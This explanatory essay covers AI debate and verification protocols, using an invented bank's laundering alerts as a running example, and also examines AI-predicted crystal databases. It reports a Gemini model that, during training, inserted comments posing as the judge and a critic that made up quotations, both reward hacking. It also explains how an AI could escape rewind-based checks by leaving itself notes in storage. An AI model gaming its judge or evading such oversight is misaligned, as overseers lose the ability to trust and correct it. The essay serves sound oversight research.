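A bank can use the main idea, narrowing a dispute until a lookup settles it, even though most alerts are not sums. In the ring around account 7, £40,000 left on March 3 and £36,000 came back on March 9. One AI argues that this was the same money, and another argues that it wasn't.

Under the bank's first rule, debaters may cite a transfer only by its ledger number. A program looks up the number and shows the judge the date, the amount and both accounts. If the transfer doesn't exist or doesn't match the debater's description, the program strikes out the citation. This stops debaters from inventing evidence, but they can still leave evidence out.

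Under the second rule, each debater must say which transfer is missing from the other's case. The first AI has cited the five transfers that form the ring. The second answers that the last account in the ring received £500,000 from a supermarket on March 8, so the £36,000 could have come from there. The judge then asks the first AI what is missing from the second's case, and it cites a £500,000 payment from that account to a payroll company an hour later. The judge has now seen seven of the 40 million transfers, and the supermarket explanation looks much weaker.

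A debater can also answer that nothing is missing. The opponent can refute that by finding one more transfer, and has both the data and a reason to look. In Ought's experiment, the opposing expert had no way to point out missing evidence. The second rule provides a way, as long as the missing evidence is in the ledger and at least one debater notices it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

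Cross-examination requires the prover to write out everything, while in a recursive debate the prover gives details only where the challenger asks. For the ledger, the prover could state one total for the first half of the year's transfers and another for the second half. The challenger picks the half whose total is wrong, the prover splits that half again, and after at most 26 rounds a single transfer is left.

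This works only if the challenger can tell which half is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false but even a skilled opponent can't find the flaw. Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it arose naturally in experiments.

The standard example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but if the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose a prover claims that such a product is prime. The prover splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. The quick test shows both AIs that one of these 100 claims is false, but neither can tell which. The challenger has to guess, and the prover splits the chosen range into 100 smaller ones. After three rounds, the chance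 that the challenger has picked the false claim every time is one in a million.

Here the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions don't have one. The judge also can't just take the challenger's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger would say the same about a sound argument.

A similar problem could arise at a bank. Suppose a car dealer's books list 400 sales, all with convincing paperwork, but both AIs can infer from other records that one sale was invented to explain a deposit. If the prover claims that all 400 sales are genuine, the challenger knows the claim is false but can't identify the fake sale.

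An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation by making the prover write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. An honest debater of ordinary ability can then always win. But for a large change to a program, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in June 2025, is meant to keep the prover's argument short. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

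1. The estimator gives a probability that the prover's main claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

At the end, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, or loses points if it named the wrong direction. The prover can also gain points before the end by showing that the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its earlier ones.

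The dealer's books show why this helps, if we simplify the debate to one round. The estimator rates the main claim as almost certainly false and gives each sale a 399 in 400 chance (99.75%) of being genuine. The prover picks a sale and challenges its probability as too low. It gains 0.0025 points if the sale is genuine and loses 0.9975 if the sale is the invented one. Since the prover can't identify the invented sale, it can expect 399 small gains for every large loss. These cancel exactly, so the estimator's low probability for the main claim stands.

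But suppose all 400 sales are genuine and the prover knows it. The estimator can give the same probabilities as before, and the prover can gain at most 0.0025 points by exposing an error, so an honest prover with a true claim does hardly better than a dishonest one.

For this reason the protocol requires the argument to be stable. Suppose each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For the dealer's books ρ is 400, because the conclusion is false if any one of the sales was invented. Arguments that combine many independent pieces of evidence can have a much smaller ρ.

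The prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim it makes. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can still fail on a particular one. The estimator's work grows very fast with the number of claims in each split. The bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The prover would therefore have to split the dealer's 400 sales in several stages.

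The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is true. This is safer than accepting a false one, but a bank that relied on the protocol would turn away some honest dealers. The original definition of stability also contained an error that affected the main theorem, which three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected.

### Arguments that depend on too many facts

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims and says which are true. The opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is correct, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at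 random and the debate continues with that one.

In their example, a claim is true if most of the relevant published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says that 66 support the claim. If most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it either, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't. But if the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, one wrongly included paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50.

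If the chance is one in four at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a one in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. The bank could raise that to 95% by repeating the debate about 190 times. That is a lot of debates, but if each claim had 99 parts, the bank would have to check about 970,000 claims to cover the bottom of the tree.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but not any knowledge of how they reach them. So when an argument of this kind depends on all its parts, better debate rules won't let people check it with little effort.

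The opponent in this protocol needs to understand how the parts of the argument fit together and then choose at random, but it doesn't have to spot the false claim. A program could do much of the opponent's work, which suggests that some claims can be checked without a second AI.

### Robust answers and a single AI

Chen and colleagues show how to do this when the answer is robust. Suppose a computation relies on facts, each of which someone could look up or ask a person to judge. Its answer is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of those facts never changes the answer. If a changed fact leads the computation to look up different facts later, those count as changes only if they are also wrong.

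Suppose the bank asks whether most of a supplier's 10,000 invoices match a real delivery, and only 4,000 do. The correct answer is no. This answer is 0.1-robust because it would still be no if 1,000 of the 10,000 facts changed, since the matches would then reach at most 5,000, exactly half.

An AI arguing the opposite has to supply a table in which more than 5,000 invoices match, so at least 1,001 entries must be false. The bank checks entries at random, and each check has more than a 10% chance of finding a false one. By the detection formula, 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

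The same reasoning works for any robust answer, meaning one that would still be correct if up to a share ε of the AI's facts were wrong. The AI can reach a false answer only if more than that share of its facts are false. The number of checks needed is therefore proportional to 1/ε (about 3/ε for 95% confidence) and doesn't depend on how many facts there are.

The bank doesn't need an AI for this example, since it could settle the question by examining about 65 random invoices itself. The method is more useful when a long calculation leads from the facts to the answer, or when earlier facts determine which ones the AI looks up next. The AI then also has to prove that the answer follows from the table, and that it completed the table before it learned which entries the bank would check. If it knew those entries in advance, it could fill them in truthfully and lie about everything else.

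In one of the protocols from Chen and colleagues, the AI first sends a hash, a short code computed from the table. Finding a different table with the same hash would take far too much computing, so the AI can't change the table later. The AI then gives a short proof that the answer follows from that table, and the bank checks a number of facts proportional to 1/ε. Other versions work even against an AI with unlimited computing power, but they require more work from the bank.

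### When one transfer decides the answer

Sampling fails when changing a few facts can change the answer. Suppose money from account A reached account B through a single transfer, and the AI leaves that transfer out and says that no money arrived. Only one fact in 40 million is false, so a sample of 29 would include it less than once in a million tries. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the bank would have to check 38 million transfers.

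Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol can handle every computation of this kind. If the answer depends on every fact and the facts follow no pattern, the bank has to check all of them. But for this particular question, a certificate can prove that no route exists, and in a debate, a challenger that finds the transfer only has to name it.

Storing the data differently can also help. Chen and colleagues show that a single lookup is enough if the data is stored as a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula that spreads each fact over a much larger table. Two such tables that differ in one original fact differ almost everywhere, so checking a random entry will almost certainly expose a lie. Any database can be converted into this form. A bank could have a trusted program convert its ledger, but nobody knows how to convert an investigator's judgment.

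Robustness is a more natural requirement for human judgments, because people make mistakes and an answer that one mistaken reviewer could overturn is of little use. An overseer can often make an answer more robust by taking the majority view of several people.

### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues found another way to stop an AI from changing its answers during questioning. Whoever controls the computer an AI runs on can return it to an earlier state, which is impossible with a human witness. The overseer saves a copy of the AI just after it has completed the table, asks about one entry, then restores the copy and asks about another. The AI never sees the other questions, so it can no more adapt its answers to them than if it had written the table down in advance. The method needs no cryptography, and the guarantee holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power.

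The method was tested on images of handwritten digits. For each vote, a simple classifier saw six pixels of an image and judged whether it showed a particular digit. The claim to verify was that most of the votes were yes. The number of votes ranged from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶), but the overseer's program had to check a median of about 76, and this hardly changed with the total. The answers were typically about 0.31-robust, so the probability that 76 checks would all miss the false votes is 0.69⁷⁶, less than one in a trillion.

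The overseer had to look up far fewer votes, but the prover needed about 60 times as long as it would have taken to count them all directly. Direct counting was also faster for the overseer until there were about seven million votes. These timings somewhat understate the method's benefit, because looking up a vote took almost no time in the test. If each vote were a human judgment, reducing the number of lookups would matter far more.

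The test was also easy. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images whose answers were fairly robust, and they acknowledge that for a simple majority like this, an overseer could have sampled a similar number of votes without any proof.

The most important assumption is that the AI keeps no memory across rewinds. If it can write to a file, a database or another computer that the overseer doesn't also restore, it can leave itself a note about each question. Many AI agents have this kind of storage. A bank would have to run the AI on a sealed machine and restore the whole machine each time, which it can't do if it can only access the AI over the internet.

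### When the person checks wrongly

All of these guarantees assume that whoever carries out a check does it correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

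1 − c(1 − q).

This bound assumes the worst case, in which every incorrect check counts as a pass. For the supplier's invoices, q is 0.9, so if investigators carry out 95% of checks correctly, the bound is 1 − 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.905. The bank then needs only 31 checks, up from 29, to keep its chance of accepting a false claim below 5%.

Mistakes affect true claims much more, because under the bank's weakest-link rule a single failed check is enough to reject a claim. If any bungled check might fail, the bank can count on accepting a true claim only when all 31 checks are done correctly. The probability of that is 0.95³¹, or about 20%, and it would be lower if the AI sometimes answered a question badly. To be sure of accepting 90% of true claims, the bank would need investigators who get more than 99.6% of checks right.

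A simple remedy is to have a second investigator repeat any failed check and to reject the claim only if the check fails again. If the two investigators make mistakes independently, 32 checks are enough to keep false acceptances below 5%, and the bank will accept at least 92% of true claims.

Several easy checks can also be better than one complete but difficult one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify that an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. A person who redoes the whole multiplication has a 93.8% chance of getting it right, so a wrong result could be accepted 6.2% of the time. A known shortcut is much easier to carry out but can miss a wrong result half the time. Repeating the shortcut five times takes the same total effort as redoing the multiplication, but it reduces the person's chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, and they would still accept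 at least 91% of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues assumed the human error rates rather than measuring them, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would be reliable enough too.

Investigators will want to ask about entries that look suspicious rather than pick every question at random. They can do this without losing the guarantee if each question has a fixed chance, set in advance, of being drawn at random. If that chance is one half, each question is at least half as likely to expose a false claim as a purely random one, even if the investigators' suspicions are always wrong. The bank would therefore need about twice as many questions for the same guarantee.

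## What experiments show about debate

Most of the proofs about debate assume ideal debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake when checking. Experiments with real debaters and judges give mixed results, which depend a lot on what the judge could see. In some experiments, the judge saw only the evidence that the debaters chose to reveal. In others, the judge could see the whole problem but still found it hard to tell whether an answer was right. An investigator at the invented bank faces both difficulties. They can open any transfer, but somebody has to tell them which of the 40 million to open, and then they have to decide what it means.

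### Evidence that only the debaters can read

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 proposal included a small experiment in which a judge classified images of handwritten digits but saw only a few pixels. The judge was more accurate with the information that the debaters revealed, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

Later researchers tested debate on reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers. Most of the study's debaters had experience in competitive debate. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert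 argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models as the debaters. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
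| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help, and AI judges 48%. The researchers had each debater write 16 versions of an argument and submit the most persuasive one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is probably the best experimental support for the main hope behind debate, that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can reply.

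GPT-4 did worse in the earlier study partly because it kept repeating quotations and hardly engaged with its opponent. It was also less able than people to persuade judges of a wrong answer. Judges were wrong 13% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 40% of the time when a human consultant did. Current models are probably better than GPT-4 at this kind of deception, which would make consultancy more dangerous.

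Part of debate's advantage in these studies comes from debaters finding the passages that matter. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. But the amount of evidence revealed can't fully explain the advantage. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. In 52% of judges' mistakes in human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence without being asked.

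A bank needs debaters who can retrieve the relevant evidence, since nobody can read its ledger, but retrieval is much harder in a ledger than in a short story. Even when honest debaters had read the whole story, they failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges stopped too soon, giving a verdict after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Nobody could then answer their final reasoning, which a bank can fix by requiring one more round.

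The results also depend on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. At the bank, the rule that debaters must cite transfers by ledger number would serve the same purpose.

### Evidence that the judge can see

Zhang and colleagues point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that everyday use of AI, in which a person accepts or rejects one model's answer, has the structure of consultancy. But the hidden-story experiments may make consultancy look worse than it is in ordinary practice, because they instruct the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, and a bank's AI gets no such instruction.

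Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were programming tasks and puzzles about patterns in grids, and the judge could see the whole problem and solution. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics.

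The judges were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 61% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
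| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

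On code and logic, debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points. That range includes a second test of the larger Qwen pair, in which a simpler prompt halved the gain. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With maths included, debate beat consultancy in five of the eight comparisons.

In the maths rows, however, consultancy is a weak baseline, because it made every judge worse than reading the solution alone. For gpt-oss on maths, debate beats consultancy by six points but does no better than reading the solution alone. An overseer should therefore compare debate with the simplest alternative as well as with consultancy.

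Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. For the three successful pairs on code and logic, judges who saw only a single critique reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs in which debate helped and failed for the other two. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done some checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the one they propose is plausible and easy to test.

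Even the successful judges may not have added much. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, so an overseer could have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdict. The larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Cases the critic gets wrong are probably harder, so some of that drop would have happened even if the judge had worked independently. But the update concludes that judges were likely "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check for themselves.

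This would be fine if the critic were always honest and competent, but then the overseer wouldn't need a judge. These critics were free to agree with the proposer, so the experiments also don't show what happens when a critic has a reason to mislead. A commenter on the update objected that the procedure "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial.

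### People who judge without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people recruited online. Each participant read two statements about a technology and chose the one they believed. In one pair, the first statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second said that it only supported research into them. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each taking three short turns, and chose again. They had to agree not to look anything up.

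The study had 507 participants in five conditions, but the main result comes from the 92 in the debate condition, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

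The switches are fairly good evidence that debate moved people toward the truth, but not that it made them reliable. With only 92 people, the 95% interval for the 57.6% accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also began ten points behind the consultancy group, and with groups of this size, the nine-point difference in their final scores could easily be due to chance.

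Judges with 57.6% accuracy would be far too unreliable to review the invented bank's 1,000 flagged accounts, 800 of which are used for money laundering. If they were equally accurate on both kinds of account, they would remove 115 of the 200 false alarms but also clear 339 laundering accounts, so the bank would do better to accept every flag.

Combining several judges' votes improved accuracy somewhat. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy was 65%. In a separate condition, people who discussed the debate were no more accurate afterward. More confident judges tended to be more accurate, but even those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were wrong about a quarter of the time.

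These people did much worse than the judges in the hidden-story experiments. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but the debaters here had no checked quotations to offer. Each participant also judged only one debate, while Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger AI judges already knew most of the relevant facts.

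When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. A bank that uses AI judges should probably use several different models and count their votes before they discuss the case.

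### Training an AI against a judge

Developers can also use debate to train a model, as originally proposed. A judge scores the model's answers, and training changes the model to raise its scores. If the judge has blind spots, the model may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Early attempts to train debaters produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then tested whether debate prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a Gemini 2.5 model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the true answers, which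 the researchers used only to measure the results.

In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution, and its score was the share of eight judge votes that accepted it. Its scores rose throughout training, but the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and eventually the solutions got worse too. The model had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

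In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. The peaks were:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the true answers, or about 45% of the gap. Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues argue that the stability matters more. They are probably right, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so won't know when to stop.

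The critic had a strict word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic quibbled about wording, and it behaved the same way whether it was told to be honest or to attack.

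When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. A program that checks quotations would catch these, but the experiment didn't include one. With the weakened judge, letting the first model reply to the critique helped, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write many answers to each of 28 questions and kept the ones that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this, though picking the most damaging critique gave no significant further gain. Replies to the critic helped on programming and grid puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. A bank makes the same kind of selection when it has an AI write twenty explanations of an alert and shows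 investigators the most convincing one, so it can run into reward hacking even if it never trains a model.

### What supporters and sceptics make of this

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue for debate in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They expect developers to use current AI systems to judge the training of the next ones, because many tasks have no automatic test and are too long for people to judge quickly. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results. Developers would discard the critic after training, so it wouldn't matter if the critic had lied, provided that the first model's answers were correct. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts, but admit that their critic also used capital letters and bold type to demand that the judge agree.

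That argument is about producing a better model. It is little help to someone who has to rule on account 7, because the critic's lies reach that person. Carro and colleagues also found that people benefited from debate more consistently than AI judges did, which complicates the argument.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a more basic concern. It argues that a debate can establish the right claim and still steer how the judge interprets the evidence, or influence later judgments. For instance, a debate might correctly show that £36,000 returned to account 7, but leave the investigator convinced that every payment through a supermarket supplier is suspicious. Every experiment above that scored only the verdict would count this debate as a success. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says that its authors know of no research on how to extend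 human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code from automated research.

None of these experiments tested debate on a large graph or a molecule. The stories, programs and puzzles were small enough for one model to read in full. The experiments that tested debate on code or used it in training had only AI judges, and those with human judges used stories or general knowledge. The hidden-story studies checked quotations against a text, but no experiment checked quotations from a database of millions of records, where an accurate quotation can mislead by leaving out the records around it.

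The evidence is much stronger for one competent critic whose claims the judge can check than for long arguments between evenly matched debaters. This evidence justifies a bank running a trial.

### A test to run before adopting debate

1. Collect past alerts with known outcomes, for example 100 that proved true and 100 that proved false. They should come from the bank's own data and include some large, tangled cases.

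2. Have the critic judge every alert, and have one group of investigators judge them without the critic. If the critic isn't more accurate than the investigators, debate is unlikely to help.

3. Have a second group judge the same alerts with one critique each. Add a third group with a full debate if the bank is considering one, since rebuttals helped in some experiments and not in others.

4. Look separately at the alerts that the critic got wrong, and plant some false critiques. Investigators who check the critic's claims should reject many of them.

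5. Apply the error rates to the real mix of alerts. Half of the test alerts are false, but only a fifth of the bank's flagged accounts are.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| | False alerts accepted | True alerts rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators alone | 40 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 72.5% |
| Critic alone | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 85% |
| Investigators with a critique | 24 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 82% |

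The critique seems to help, raising the investigators' accuracy by 9.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 18 points. But suppose that of the 30 alerts the critic got wrong, investigators who read the critique judged 9 correctly, and those who didn't read it judged 16 correctly. Then the critic's mistakes are misleading people who would have done better without the critique.

On the bank's 1,000 flagged accounts, investigators alone would make 200 errors, as many as if they had accepted every flag. With a critique they would make 144, and the critic alone would make 120. In that case, the bank should send investigators to get the invoices and interviews that the critic doesn't have, rather than ask them to reread what it has already read.

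## Comparing the AI's judgments with later outcomes

An overseer can learn whether an AI's judgment was right without following its reasoning. If the AI predicts that heating two powders will produce a certain compound, a chemist can heat them and see. If it says that an account belongs to a money launderer, an investigation or a police case may eventually show whether that's true. This check works even when nobody knows how to split the judgment into parts or argue about it.

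### How to run the comparison

1. Record the predictions first, with a date and a definition of success. A bank might count an account as a launderer's if investigators report it to the authorities within 18 months. Without a definition, people tend to stretch the prediction to fit the result.

2. Choose at least some of the cases to test at random. A team that tests only the most promising predictions learns nothing about the others.

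3. Measure the outcome, preferably through someone who doesn't know what the AI predicted.

4. Compare the AI with a simple baseline. Suppose chemists make 30 of 50 compounds that an AI proposed. That sounds impressive, but perhaps they could also make 28 of 50 that came from a crude rule, such as swapping one element in a known compound for its neighbor in the periodic table. The AI is then four percentage points ahead, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

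Outcomes can also test whether scores are accurate, but only across many cases. Suppose 200 investigated accounts had scores close to 0.7. If the scores are accurate, about 140 should turn out to be used for money laundering. If only 100 are, the bank should read a score of 0.7 as a 50% chance of laundering.

### A database of 384,870 crystals

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that their system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. They listed almost 400,000 as stable, meaning that by their calculations these crystals would not break down into other compounds. They called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

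Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, reported that laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted materials, and that another group had used GNoME's predictions to help make new chlorides. This is evidence that some predictions are right. But the 736 materials are about 0.2% of the list, and they are not a random sample, because chemists try to make what they expect to succeed and rarely publish their failures.

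Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, picked ten of the 384,870 entries in the stable list at random and searched a database of known crystals for each one. In all ten cases they found a known compound with essentially the same structure, usually in a more symmetrical form. Ten is a small sample, however. If 26% of the list, or about 100,000 crystals, had entirely new structures, a random ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

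The symmetry is missing because GNoME's calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, where each element can have its own fixed positions. Real crystals usually form at high temperatures, which favor mixing. Terbium and samarium atoms, for example, are almost the same size and carry the same charge, so they would almost certainly share the same positions at random. The predicted crystal then turns out to be a variant of a known one.

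Cheetham and Seshadri also compared GNoME's whole list with known crystals, which took no laboratory work. The four most common symmetry types on the list cover about a third of it, and all four lack a center of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types of known crystal lacks a center of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of structures. About 11% of the list contains highly radioactive elements, including actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

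They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. However, they considered the proposed combinations of elements credible and the underlying approach sound. GNoME seems to be much better at finding plausible combinations of elements than at finding new kinds of crystal, but a single count of "stable materials" includes both.

### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. These measurements form a row of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared the peaks with those expected for the target material and decided whether the synthesis had worked.

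*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted during the lab's 17-day run, according to Chemistry World. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious concerns about the analysis and joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton to re-examine it.

Their team's paper, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, covers 36 compounds that the lab had classed as full successes. It finds at least one problem with 35 of them:

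| Problem | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The expected peaks fit the measured ones very poorly | 18 |
| The lab's team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the elements occupy separate positions as predicted, although a known compound has them mixed | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had made no new materials.

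One of the 36 was a magnesium nickel oxide. The prediction gave magnesium and nickel separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The lab's team then fitted a structure in which the two metals are mixed and counted the compound as a success, although chemists have studied such mixtures for years. If the team had chosen that peak as the test in advance, the prediction would have failed.

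For a lead tin antimony oxide, the measurement couldn't distinguish the predicted structure from a known one. The two have almost identical peaks, so a good fit supports both equally.

The supplement to the paper now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* explains how the software judged success. Developers had trained it to reduce the mismatch between measured and expected peaks in as few steps as possible. The lab stopped working on a target once the software estimated that more than half of the product was the right compound. But a small mismatch doesn't rule out other explanations. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also show that known compounds, including leftover ingredients, explain the measurements less well.

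Gerbrand Ceder, a senior member of the A-Lab team, conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. A formal correction by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) followed. In the correction, they explain that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-analyzed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. (These aren't the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which left out partial successes.)

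The correction settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favor. It is harder to say whether the lab made what it set out to make. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and said their fits weren't definitive. The lab's team had the original data but was judging its own work, although outside reviewers checked the re-analysis. Both sides may be largely right, because a product can contain the right elements in the right general structure without the predicted arrangement. In that case, the robots would have succeeded even though the prediction was wrong.

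### Testing against data the AI never saw

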